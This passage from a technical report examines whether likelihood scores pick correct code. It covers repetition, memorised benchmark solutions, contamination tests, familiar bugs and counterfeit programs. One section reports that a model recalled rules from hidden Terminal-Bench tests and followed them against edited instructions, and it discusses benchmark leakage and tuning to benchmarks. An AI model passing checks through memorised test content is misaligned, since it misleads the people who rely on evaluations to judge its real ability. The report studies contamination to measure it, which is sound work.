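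Averaging per token can favour a wrong program even if it has no obvious repetition. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* argues that a model may score a subtly wrong solution spread over several readable lines higher than a correct one packed into a single difficult line, because each token of the longer version is less surprising. This does not always happen. In the paper's own example, a missing check in a Java charting program, the correct fix lowered the code's entropy by 0.25, making it more predictable, while a wrong fix that passed the tests raised it by 1.18.

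### How often generated code repeats itself

A bias towards repetitive programs matters only if models write them. Liu and colleagues tested 19 open code models, released between January 2023 and April 2024, on HumanEval, its Java version, and MBPP (about 1,000 short Python problems). They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, with a limit of 512 tokens.

On the Python problems, they compared the models' output with the human solutions:

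| Share of lines | Lowest model | Median model | Highest model | Human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 1.3% | 17.2% | 35.7% | 0.5% |
| Exact or close repeats | 8.1% | 41.5% | 61.0% | 11.1% |

The second row is more relevant to tables of cases, where the lines differ only in their values. One pattern Liu and colleagues catalogued is a series of blocks that test `if k == 2`, then `if k == 3`, and return the same expression each time. On the Java problems, 6.7% to 20.7% of lines were exact repeats, but that benchmark has no human solutions for comparison.

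Much of this repetition was probably not part of the solution. Of 10,399 outputs with repetition, 89.9% reached the token limit, and whole functions and test statements were among the most common repeats. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that kept the first copy of a repeated block and deleted the rest. For six versions of DeepSeekCoder, this raised the average share of problems solved from 10.8% to 33.3%. Deleting copies cannot correct a wrong method, so many of these outputs must have contained a correct solution followed by useless text. Like a high average likelihood per token, repetition is therefore weak evidence of whether a program is correct.

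Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally repeat themselves less, but their figures for instruction training are mixed. Instruction training lowered the share of repeated lines from 35.7% to 16.8% for the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama but raised it from 7.8% to 23.6% for the largest DeepSeekCoder.

They also found less repetition on problems with longer human solutions. The fixed limit may partly cause this, since a short solution leaves more room for repeated text after it.

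Repetition was also common in everyday use. In 5,000 completions from a company's programming tool, an average of 19.9% of lines were exact repeats. This figure is hard to compare with the 0.5% for human Python solutions because it includes any duplicate line, even a lone closing brace, and most of the languages in the sample use braces. Deleting repeated blocks lowered the figure only to 18.3%, which suggests that much of the repetition was ordinary code.

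Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, makes repetition more likely, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a pool of varied samples. Dong and colleagues tested this on 512 prompts that they had chosen because they led to repetition. CodeLlama never finished a program within 1,024 tokens with greedy decoding, but it finished 58% of them with more random sampling, at a temperature of 0.8. Greedy decoding therefore leads to the same kind of text that scores highly when averaged per token.

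Only 45.5% of the greedy outputs compiled, so a tool that runs the candidates before ranking them would remove many endless loops, but it would keep program C, which compiles and passes every test.

The models in these code studies are now several generations old. Newer models still repeat themselves, though the evidence comes from other kinds of text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. All of them looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more often than larger ones in the same family. Most models also looped more on harder mathematics problems.

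*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate passages, often long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of open-ended text outputs. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Rates for code could be quite different, but even if only 1.9% of code samples were repetitive, a pool of 100 independent samples would contain at least one about 85% of the time. A single repetitive sample would be selected if it had the highest per-token average in the pool.

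## Why recited benchmark solutions score near the maximum

Repeating a line raises a program's average log-likelihood but lowers its summed log-likelihood. A program the model has memorised scores well on both, because the model gives each token a probability close to 1. Program D, the published solution to the original HumanEval problem, is the kind of text a model is likely to have memorised.

### How repeated exposure raises the score

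During training, a model receives a text one token at a time, and each step adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a particular token at some point in a text. If that token comes next, training pushes the model's raw score for it up in proportion to 1 − *p*. If a different token comes next, training pushes the score down in proportion to *p*. When a fraction *q* of the texts that reach this point continue with the token, the average push is

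$$q(1-p) - (1-q)\,p = q - p$$

The push is zero when *p* = *q*, so the probability tends to settle at the token's frequency.

In ordinary code, *q* is often well below 1. After `for idx,` one programmer writes `elem`, and others write `x` or `value`. In a benchmark solution, the text before each token includes the task description, which rarely appears anywhere except in front of that solution. Almost every copy continues in the same way, so *q* is close to 1, and each further copy pushes *p* closer to 1. A model uses the same parameters for all its texts, so one copy is rarely enough to bring *p* near 1, but popular benchmarks have many copies online, including the documentation page and the dataset card that reproduce program D.

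Memorisation also lets a model put most of the probability on a single version of a solution, instead of spreading it across different wordings, as it does with the 10,000 versions of program A.

Suppose each of D's 40 tokens has a log-probability of −0.01, or a probability of about 0.99. The table compares D's figures with the earlier ones for the other three programs. The last column uses the length penalty from *Decaf*.

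| Program | Tokens | Sum | Average | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (general) | 40 | −10 | −0.25 | −2.98 |
| B (constant) | 3 | −3.8 | −1.27 | −3.20 |
| C (table of cases) | 400 | −29 | −0.0725 | −2.32 |
| D (recited) | 40 | −0.4 | −0.01 | −0.12 |

D ranks first in every column. Correcting for length cannot put A ahead of D, because the two programs have the same number of tokens and any length correction divides both sums by the same amount.

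A model that had memorised D would probably give A a score higher than −10, since the two programs are identical up to the comparison sign. But if `<` has a probability of 0.99 at that point, `<=`, which makes A correct for the variant, can have at most 0.01, and this lowers A's score by about 4.6. Even with −0.01 for every other token, A's sum would be about −5.0 and its average −0.125, still well below D's. This assumes that the changed task description has little effect on the model's probabilities, which is not always true.

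Programs B and C score well but are rare in samples. In this model, D would be common because its whole string has a probability of about 0.67. About two samples in three would be copies of D, and a pool of five would contain at least one copy more than 99% of the time.

*LNE-Blocking* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same concentration in contaminated models, those that had test problems in their training data. As contamination increased, the models' greedy outputs overlapped more with the reference solutions, and their entropy fell. Entropy here measures uncertainty across every token the model could have written at each step. An earlier method tried to estimate a contaminated model's real ability by sampling many answers and discarding the ones that looked memorised. It needed at least 50 samples per problem, and Hou and colleagues argue that even 50 can be too few for a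 heavily contaminated model.

Their own method blocks the most probable token at the first few steps, so the model has to start its answer differently. In one example, the memorised answer is `return len(set(string.lower()))`. After blocking, a model that is good at coding could write `return len({character.lower() for character in string})` instead. Both lines count the distinct characters in a string, ignoring case, but a contaminated model would give the first a much higher likelihood.

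### Right for the original problem, wrong for the variant

D is a general program for the original HumanEval problem. Recited solutions are usually correct for the problems they were published with, because benchmark designers test their reference solutions. Choosing the most likely program may therefore work very well on an unchanged benchmark problem.

The success is weak evidence about whether the model could solve a changed version. A model that has memorised D and a model that can work out D from the description may both produce it with high likelihood and pass the tests. In the variant, where numbers exactly the threshold apart also count as close, D is a test-fitting program, but its likelihood may have hardly changed.

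Memorisation can also lead researchers to overestimate how well likelihood predicts correctness on new problems. If a model has memorised many of a benchmark's solutions, its most likely programs for that benchmark will often be correct.

### How much of HumanEval models can recite

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues measured this kind of memorisation in four public base models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. The paper uses "benchleaking" for cases where a benchmark's test examples enter the training data.

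Qin and colleagues' test relies on base models continuing to write after they finish an answer. For HumanEval, each prompt contained three solved examples and one problem to solve. The researchers turned off the rules that normally end the output, so the model kept writing until it reached the 1,024-token limit. They took four samples per problem at a low temperature (0.2), which keeps the output close to the model's most probable choices, and checked whether the extra text contained other problems from the benchmark.

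In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved problem 66, then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order with their reference solutions, although none of the four was in the prompt. It also reproduced a typo in the original description of problem 67, "examble" for "example". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced the same problem with the same typo.

A HumanEval problem counted as leaked only if the output contained its complete function header and description, followed by its complete reference solution. Differences in capitalisation and spacing did not matter, but a solution with a renamed variable did not match, nor did a different program that passed the tests. Problems already in the prompt did not count. The prompts included `has_close_elements` as a solved example, with the solution used here as program D, so the results do not show whether these models had memorised D.

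Qin and colleagues also recomputed each model's benchmark score as an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked problem as wrong but keeps it in the total. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the approximate success rate on the problems that did not leak.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Success on the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
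| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100.00 | 3.66 | 100% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.78 | 25.76 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.37 | 67.84 | 75% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.72 | 82.62 | 89% |

ERNIE's Anti-Hack score of 3.66 is a lower limit on what it can do without memorisation. The metric marked 96.3% of the problems wrong for ERNIE, so its highest possible score was 3.66%, which it reached by solving all six remaining problems. The last column is also an imperfect measure of ability, because a model may have memorised a solution without writing it out in this test.

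Results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, suggest that the strict rule missed some leakage. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ descriptions but only 6.1% of the reference solutions. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ, so ERNIE was probably reproducing the original solutions, which did not count as matches.

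ERNIE's score fell from 100% on the original tests to 84.76% on the larger HumanEval+ set, so about 15% of its programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set. MiMo's score fell by 14 points, Hy3's by 11 and DeepSeek's by 6. The two models that leaked most had the largest drops, but four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the paper does not report whether the failing programs were recitations.

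Leakage extended beyond code. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and 80.1% of GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. Across all 20 benchmarks in the study, marking leaked examples wrong cut ERNIE's average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell from 80.01 to 75.03.

The other two models kept almost all of their scores, so good benchmark results are possible with little recitation. DeepSeek's average fell from 77.95 to 76.48, and Hy3's from 79.86 to 78.55. These losses are partly an artefact, because about a third of each came from WinoGrande, a benchmark made of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. A model that sees one sentence of a pair can often write the other without having memorised it, and Qin and colleagues warn against treating those matches as leakage.

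Evidence from larger software tasks is also mixed. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, citing flawed tests and growing contamination (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues compared coding agents' work with the reference solutions for their new test-writing and refactoring tasks and found no clear evidence of leaked solutions, even though the tasks use public open-source projects.

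### Changed tasks and recalled test rules

One way to separate recitation from ability is to change the task slightly, as the variant of `has_close_elements` does. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, and updates the tests to match. One such change is to require lowercase file names.

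Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two recent models, using four attempts per original task and two per modified task:

| Success rate | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepSWE tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Modified MaxxBench tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Both models kept about four-fifths of their original success rate, so they were doing more than reciting. The drop could have several causes. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, the DeepSWE tasks were written from scratch and never added to the public projects they concern, which limits the chance that a model has seen the solutions. Developers may still have tuned their models to this style of task, which Qin and colleagues call "benchmaxxing". The modified tasks may also be harder, and the comparison does not include a model known to have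 had no exposure to DeepSWE.

A second set of experiments gives more specific evidence of memorised test content. They use Terminal-Bench, in which an agent carries out tasks through a command line and cannot see the tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in these hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

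Qin and colleagues checked this result in two ways, with one attempt per task. In the first, the models solved the tasks normally, and an automatic judge looked for hidden rules that neither the instructions nor the earlier tool outputs had given them. In the second, the researchers supplied the opening of the reasoning so that the model would continue by listing its instructions.

| Setting | Tasks with a recalled rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tasks with a recalled rule, Kimi K3 |
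|---|---|---|
| Normal solving | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. The increase therefore probably comes from the later training rather than the original web-scale data.

One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gave no vocal ranges. When K3.1 Pro listed its instructions, it included all four ranges the hidden test checked. This example alone is not conclusive, since music textbooks also give ranges for choral voices. In another task, K3.1 Pro considered an extra step in a calculation but rejected it on the grounds that its instructions forbade it, though they did not mention it. The model followed this supposed rule despite having a physical reason to doubt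 it, and its answer fell within the range the hidden test accepted.

These counts depend on an automatic judge, and Qin and colleagues call the cases "candidates". Still, general knowledge would not easily explain the large difference between the two versions of Kimi. A pass that depends on a recalled rule is poor evidence that the agent would succeed on a task with a different rule.

### Low perplexity as a test for contamination

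Memorised text has a high likelihood and therefore a low perplexity, so researchers often treat an unusually low perplexity as a sign that a text was in the model's training data.

*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models write unit tests for functions from public software projects in five programming languages. To find out whether models might have memorised the projects' existing tests, Le Quang and colleagues measured the perplexity of those tests under two code models, with some older benchmarks for comparison.

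| Text | Yi-Coder-9B | Codestral-22B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.95 | 3.07 |
| Go tests | 3.76 | 3.52 |
| Julia tests | 4.51 | 4.40 |
| PHP tests | 4.53 | 4.81 |
| TestGenEval (Python) | 5.44 | 6.92 |
| Rust tests | 5.78 | 6.11 |
| Ruby tests | 26.94 | 32.74 |

Le Quang and colleagues conclude that the models had not memorised the tests and that the risk of leakage is low. They may be right, but these figures are weak evidence. Codestral's perplexity on the Go tests is almost as low as on HumanEval, one of the most widely copied code benchmarks. There is also no agreed perplexity below which a text counts as memorised.

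The differences in perplexity between languages are also hard to interpret. The paper attributes Ruby's high perplexity to the models having seen less Ruby test code. But it also describes Ruby as widely used and Julia as having relatively little code available, yet Julia's perplexity is about one-sixth of Ruby's. Test-writing conventions and the way a tokenizer splits code also vary between languages, and either could account for part of the gap.

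A benchmark could also contain several memorised solutions like Program D and still have an unremarkable average perplexity. Yi-Coder's perplexity of 1.95 on HumanEval corresponds to an average log-likelihood of about −0.67 per token. Program D, at −0.01, would have a perplexity of 1.01.

Simple, conventional code has a low perplexity even if the model has never seen the program. There are few natural ways to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, so a competent model can easily predict most of the tokens. Qin and colleagues therefore warn that a low loss (equivalent to a low perplexity) need not mean memorisation. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) also notes that it is often hard to tell contamination from generalisation using likelihood-based methods.

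Suppose a model has memorised 100 of 1,000 programs, and a perplexity threshold flags 95 of those 100. If 20% of the other 900 programs are conventional enough to fall below the same threshold, it also flags 180 programs that the model has not memorised. About two-thirds of the 275 flagged programs are then false alarms.

Min-K% Prob, a method that Hou and colleagues describe, reduces the problem by averaging log-likelihood over only the least probable tokens in a text. An unseen program usually contains a few tokens that are hard to guess, such as an unusual variable name, even when the rest is routine. If the model has memorised the program, those tokens are probable too. The method helps less with very short or simple functions, which may have no hard tokens.

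The continuation test largely avoids the ambiguity, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long problem description, a particular solution and a typing error by chance. However, the test can miss memorised text, and Qin and colleagues note that finding no matches does not prove that the training data was free of test examples.

### Paraphrased copies

Training data can also contain a benchmark problem in different words, with a differently written solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all of it from later stages. They found at least one such paraphrase for every MBPP problem they examined and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

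In one pair, both programs flatten a nested list, but the benchmark solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the training example processes each inner list recursively. A text-matching filter would not match them. No standard filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the paraphrases.

The MBPP figure needs some caution because many of the benchmark's problems ask for common operations taught in any programming course. Di and colleagues exclude such trivial tasks from their contamination counts for this reason. They also distinguish identical tasks from near-identical ones, which differ only in a detail such as a constraint or the output format. In their hand-labelled sample of 540 pairs of tasks with similar descriptions, 108 were near-identical and only 29 were identical. The variant of `has_close_elements` is near-identical to the original, so a solution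 learned from one would often be slightly wrong for the other.

Training on many copies of one solution pushes the same tokens towards probability 1, whereas training on paraphrases should spread the increase over several members of a behaviour class. A model could therefore get better at a problem without giving any single solution a score like D's, and neither a perplexity check nor the continuation test would reliably detect this.

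Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on either exact copies or paraphrases of half of the MBPP problems. Exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on those problems but by only 2 points on the other half. Paraphrases raised it by 9 points on the first half and 7 on the other. Across the benchmarks they studied, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so even the improvement on unseen problems was largely specific to one benchmark's style of task.

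## When the familiar program is the wrong one

A program can score well because it resembles the training data, even if the model has never memorised a copy of it. Likelihood measures how expected a program is after a given prompt. The expected program can be wrong when the code people usually write after similar prompts contains a common mistake or solves a slightly different task.

### What a perfect model would rank first

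If a model matched the frequencies in its training data exactly, its probability *p*(*y* | *x*) would equal the share of training texts beginning with prompt *x* that continue with program *y*. Ranking programs by summed log-likelihood would then rank them by how often they follow the prompt. A program's correctness would affect its rank only by affecting how often people wrote it after that prompt.

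For most common tasks, ranking programs by likelihood works well. Nearly everyone who writes a function to find the largest number in a list gets it right, and public code has often been used and repaired to some extent. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* argues that defects are relatively rare in training data, so a well-trained model tends to assign faulty code a low probability. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of one simple single-statement bug per 1,600 lines of Java.

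The variant of `has_close_elements` is a less ordinary task. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 functions written for prompts of this kind. For 900 of them, the task is to check for two numbers closer together than the threshold, and the author writes `<`. For the other 100, numbers exactly the threshold apart also count. Of these, 70 authors write `<=`, and 30 overlook the detail and write `<`.

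A perfect model would give `<=` a probability of 0.7 after the second kind of prompt. A real model also generalises from similar prompts, and only 7% of the whole group use `<=`. If the model gives weight *w* to the exact wording and 1 − *w* to the group, then

$$p(\texttt{<=}) = 0.7\,w + 0.07\,(1-w)$$

This exceeds one half only if *w* is greater than about 0.68. Below that, program D outranks program A, even though most people who tried this task solved it.

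If 60 of the 100 authors had made the mistake, D would rank first even with *w* = 1, because the model would be accurately predicting a common error. Closer attention to the prompt can fix the first failure but not this one.

### Swapped names

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested the first failure with an extreme case in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `print(x)` returns the length of `x`, and `len(x)` displays `x`.

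The researchers collected 1,000 functions from 559 public code repositories. Each function had a description and used at least two built-ins. They added a line above each function's header that swapped two of these built-ins, then compared the likelihood of the original body, which was now wrong, with that of a correct body in which the two names were exchanged. The bodies were otherwise identical, so a difference in length or repetition could hardly explain the result.

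Every model tested, including GPT-3, Codex and CodeGen, gave the wrong body the higher likelihood every time. In some families the preference grew with model size. The correlation between log model size and log loss on the task was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for Meta's OPT models. CodeGen showed little trend, and the larger of the two Codex models did better than the smaller. Each family had only a few sizes, so these correlations are rough.

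This outcome follows from the frequency argument. Lines that swap built-ins are very rare, whereas the usual body very often follows headers like these. A larger model can learn the usual pattern more firmly without learning to apply the exception.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues could not get likelihoods for given texts from chat models, so they showed the models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time.

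Those results are now history. The same lead researcher returned to the benchmark with newer models in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025):

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.65% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, asked to reason first | 14.35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% |

DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, was run on only a tenth of the test set because of the cost. Even so, its score shows that a reasoning model can handle the swap, and the stronger models released since probably can too.

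These percentages record choices, not likelihoods, so they do not show which body R1 would assign a higher likelihood without reasoning first. If a tool scores a program after the model has reasoned about it, the reasoning becomes part of the prompt and should raise the likelihood of whichever body it supports, even if that body is wrong.

Few programmers swap `len` and `print`, but unusual context also arises by accident. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models unfinished programs that already contained a changed operator or a likely bug from a real submission. The models completed these programs much less successfully than clean ones. The usual continuation fits the code that people normally write before it, and may not work with the code that is actually there.

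### Known bugs and their fixes

The second failure, where the familiar program is a common mistake, is harder to study because nobody can count every attempt at a task. Jesse and colleagues used 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects, each of which programmers had later fixed by changing a single statement. The code before that statement was the same in the buggy and fixed versions, and the models had to continue from it.

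| Model | Wrote the known bug | Wrote the known fix | Wrote something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion parameters | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 |
| Codex (Davinci) | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 |

Codex reproduced the bug about twice as often as the fix. The dataset contains only places where a person had already made a mistake, so this does not mean that two-thirds of Codex's code was wrong. Larger models did better here, unlike with the swapped names. The ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 in the smallest CodeGen model to 1.30 in the largest.

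Codex's completions had nearly the same likelihood whether they matched the bug or the fix. Completions that matched neither had lower likelihood, and about 90% of those the researchers checked by hand were wrong. Likelihood could therefore help discard many bad completions, but it was little help in telling the bug from the fix.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often the models wrote bugs. Jesse and colleagues had another model write a comment about the corrected code and placed it just before the gap. Codex then wrote 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes. The comment may have hinted at the answer, but a comment based on the buggy code also lowered Codex's ratio of bugs to fixes, to about 1.6. The same kind of comment raised the ratio for the largest CodeGen model from 1.30 to about 1.5.

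*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. GPT-4o's next line exactly matched the historical bug in 152 cases and the fix in 151. DeepSeek-R1 did only slightly better, reproducing 65 bugs and 76 fixes, so a model that reasons well about swapped names can still repeat ordinary mistakes.

Memorisation probably explains some of these matches. On a newer set of bugs, from 2021 to 2023, GPT-4o reproduced the exact fix 212 times and the exact bug only 117 times. But among completions that only resembled one version, 450 were closer to the bug and 330 were closer to the fix. Guo and colleagues measured resemblance by textual similarity and didn't run the code, so the exact matches are stronger evidence.

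*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examined memorisation more directly. The researchers searched for the buggy and fixed versions of the same 16,899 bugs as Jesse and colleagues in The Stack v2, a public collection of code used to train the models they tested. They found neither version for 67% of the bugs. When they found only one, it was more often the fix.

The models nevertheless wrote the bugs far more often than the fixes, especially when they had seen the bug. Having seen the fix helped only slightly. A plausible explanation is that the buggy line resembles many correct lines elsewhere, as program D resembles correct solutions to the original problem. This is more plausible than models simply repeating the version they had seen more often, which should have favored the fixes.

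The search checked for overlapping stretches of 50 characters, so it could miss a bug that appeared in a slightly different form. Code datasets also contain old bugs that have since been fixed. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 are outdated copies, and that about 17% of the newer versions fix a bug.

### Why buggy lines also tend to look unusual

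These findings seem to conflict with *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, which found buggy lines less predictable than other lines. That study covered 8,296 bug-fixing changes in ten Java projects. It measured predictability with a simple model that counts short token sequences in the file itself and in the rest of the project.

In bug fixes that removed at most two lines, the buggy lines had about 1.7 bits more entropy per token than other lines, and fixing them lowered their entropy by about 1.6 bits. Across fixes that removed up to 30 lines, these differences shrank to about 0.8 and 0.55 bits. One likely reason is that large fixes also replace harmless lines near the bug.

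In a typical example from the networking library Netty, a programmer called `setSuccess` instead of `trySuccess`. The right name already appeared three times in the file, so the correction lowered the line's entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits. In another case, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The copied line looked familiar, and fixing it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits.

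A mixture of bugs like these can produce both findings at once. Suppose a model completes 100 places where programmers made mistakes, with these invented probabilities:

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Probability of the buggy line | Probability of the fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd slip | 60 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Familiar mistake | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the model completes each location once, it will write about 20 bugs and fewer than 9 fixes, even though the buggy lines look less natural on average, with a mean log-probability of −5.8 compared with −3.4 for the fixed lines. Unusual bugs pull down the buggy lines' average, but the model almost never writes them, so nearly all of its own mistakes are familiar ones.

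The studies also used different models and bugs, which may explain part of the contrast. Bug size probably does not explain it, because the entropy gap was largest for small bugs and the later studies looked only at small bugs.

People seem to overlook familiar mistakes too. Jesse and colleagues found that the bugs Codex reproduced had originally lasted for a median of 265 changes to the project before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix instead. The longer-lived bugs may have been harder to notice, or they may have had more time to spread into the training data.

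Low likelihood can therefore be a useful warning sign of mistakes in code written by a person. It is less useful for choosing among a model's own samples, because sampling already excludes most strange-looking mistakes.

### Wrong programs that models take for correct

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, studied the mistakes that remain after sampling. They call a program counterfeit if a model writes it at a moderate temperature and it passes a weak check but is wrong. For HumanEval, a program passed the check if it passed at least 10% of an enlarged set of tests. One of their example programs is supposed to report whether any two strings in a list have the same length.

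The counterfeit version loops over the pairs from `zip(s, s)` and returns `True` as soon as it finds a pair whose strings have equal length. But `zip(s, s)` pairs each string with itself, so the function returns `True` for every non-empty list. It is almost program B, but its loop and comparison make it look like a serious attempt. Program A avoids this mistake with the line `if idx != idx2`.

Gu and colleagues gave models task descriptions with equal numbers of correct and counterfeit programs, and asked whether each program was correct. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 answered correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of their errors were accepting counterfeits as correct. GPT-4 reached about 80% and did not share this bias.

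In another test, the models saw only a program and an input and had to predict the output. For counterfeits, all the models except GPT-4 often gave the output a correct program would have produced. They had not seen the task description, so they must have inferred the intended function from how the code looked. The models found counterfeits from other models about as hard to judge as their own, which also suggests that the difficulty comes from the programs themselves.

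The models were no better at repairing counterfeits. When a model was told only that its program was wrong, repairing it worked better than starting again for just 14 of 82 HumanEval problems with CodeLlama and 35 of 81 with DeepSeek-Coder.

These tests asked models for judgements and did not compare likelihoods, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models are probably much better at spotting a mistake like `zip(s, s)`. Program D would be a harder test, because its algorithm is sound and it neglects one detail of the task. Gu and colleagues sort most counterfeits into faulty algorithms, neglected details like D's, and missed corner cases.

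### One token against forty

Programs A and D have the same tokens up to the comparison sign. Let *h* be the code before the sign, and leave out the comments. The difference between their scores is then

$$S(A \mid x) - S(D \mid x) = \log \frac{p(\texttt{<=} \mid x, h)}{p(\texttt{<} \mid x, h)} + \Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in the log-probabilities of the tokens after the sign. Both programs end in the same way, so Δ should be small. Suppose that the model understands the variant fairly well and gives `<=` a probability of 0.8 and `<` a probability of 0.2. A's summed log-likelihood is then about 1.4 higher than D's, and likelihood ranks the general program first.

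In a real pool, however, the programs also differ in their names, layout and comments. The effects below are again invented:

| Change to program A | Change in the sum | Still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `<=` with `<` | −1.4 | No |
| Rename `elem2` to `other` | −2.5 | Yes |
| Add a short comment | −9 | Yes |
| Compute the distance inside the condition, without a variable | +3 | Yes |

A version of D that leaves out the `distance` variable would score 1.6 above A, even though the model strongly favours the correct sign.

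Suppose such differences in style give the programs' scores a standard deviation of 5 and are unrelated to the sign. If we compared one program with `<=` and one with `<`, the correct one would have the higher score only about 58% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, the figure would be about 69%. Both are lower than the 80% of this model's samples that have the correct sign. The top program in a pool would usually be correct, but mainly because most programs in the pool are correct.

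Averaging does not help because it shrinks the sign's advantage along with everything else, to 0.035 per token in a 40-token program. A score based on a program's least probable token loses less of this information, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that it consistently favoured fixes over bugs.

A program's likelihood score can depend on features unrelated to correctness. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* notes that tokens near the start of a text are often improbable because the model has little context, and that rare constants, separators and library names can also be improbable. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) compared programming languages and found that shell scripts had the highest perplexity for all 18 models tested.

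A line's entropy also depends on its type. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, declarations with new names had high entropy, and the opening lines of loops had low entropy. When the researchers used raw entropy to choose 5% of the lines for inspection, they found bugs only 17% better than with a random choice. When they adjusted for the type of line and how often that type had contained bugs before, they did more than twice as well as random.

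In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) tested whether models could distinguish code changes that preserve a program's behaviour from those that alter it. They took short Python programs and either renamed variables or rewrote loops, which preserved behaviour, or changed an operator, which altered it. They used models to score whether each pair of programs was equivalent. Random ordering would give an average precision of about 42, and simple text-matching methods scored 48 to 55. The 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama reached 71, but the other general and code language models scored between 34 and 51.

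A model may still find a difference that hardly affects a program's likelihood. In the game Miceli Barone and colleagues devised, one model alters a program, and another must find an input on which the two versions behave differently. GPT-4o-mini, which almost always failed the swapped-name test, found such an input for 88% of the altered programs in one set, before any training on the game. Many of the alterations were easy, so the figure does not show how GPT-4o-mini would do on A and D.

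## How well likelihood predicts correctness

A likelihood score can fail in all these ways and still pick correct programs more often than chance. Researchers have tested how well likelihood predicts correctness with two kinds of experiment. In one, they score a single answer to each of many problems and check whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. In the other, they score several answers to the same problem and check whether the highest-scoring one is correct.

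Only experiments with several answers to the same problem give direct evidence about reranking. A score that separates solved problems from unsolved ones can instead help a programmer decide which answers to check. Likelihood may work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

### Telling solved problems from unsolved ones

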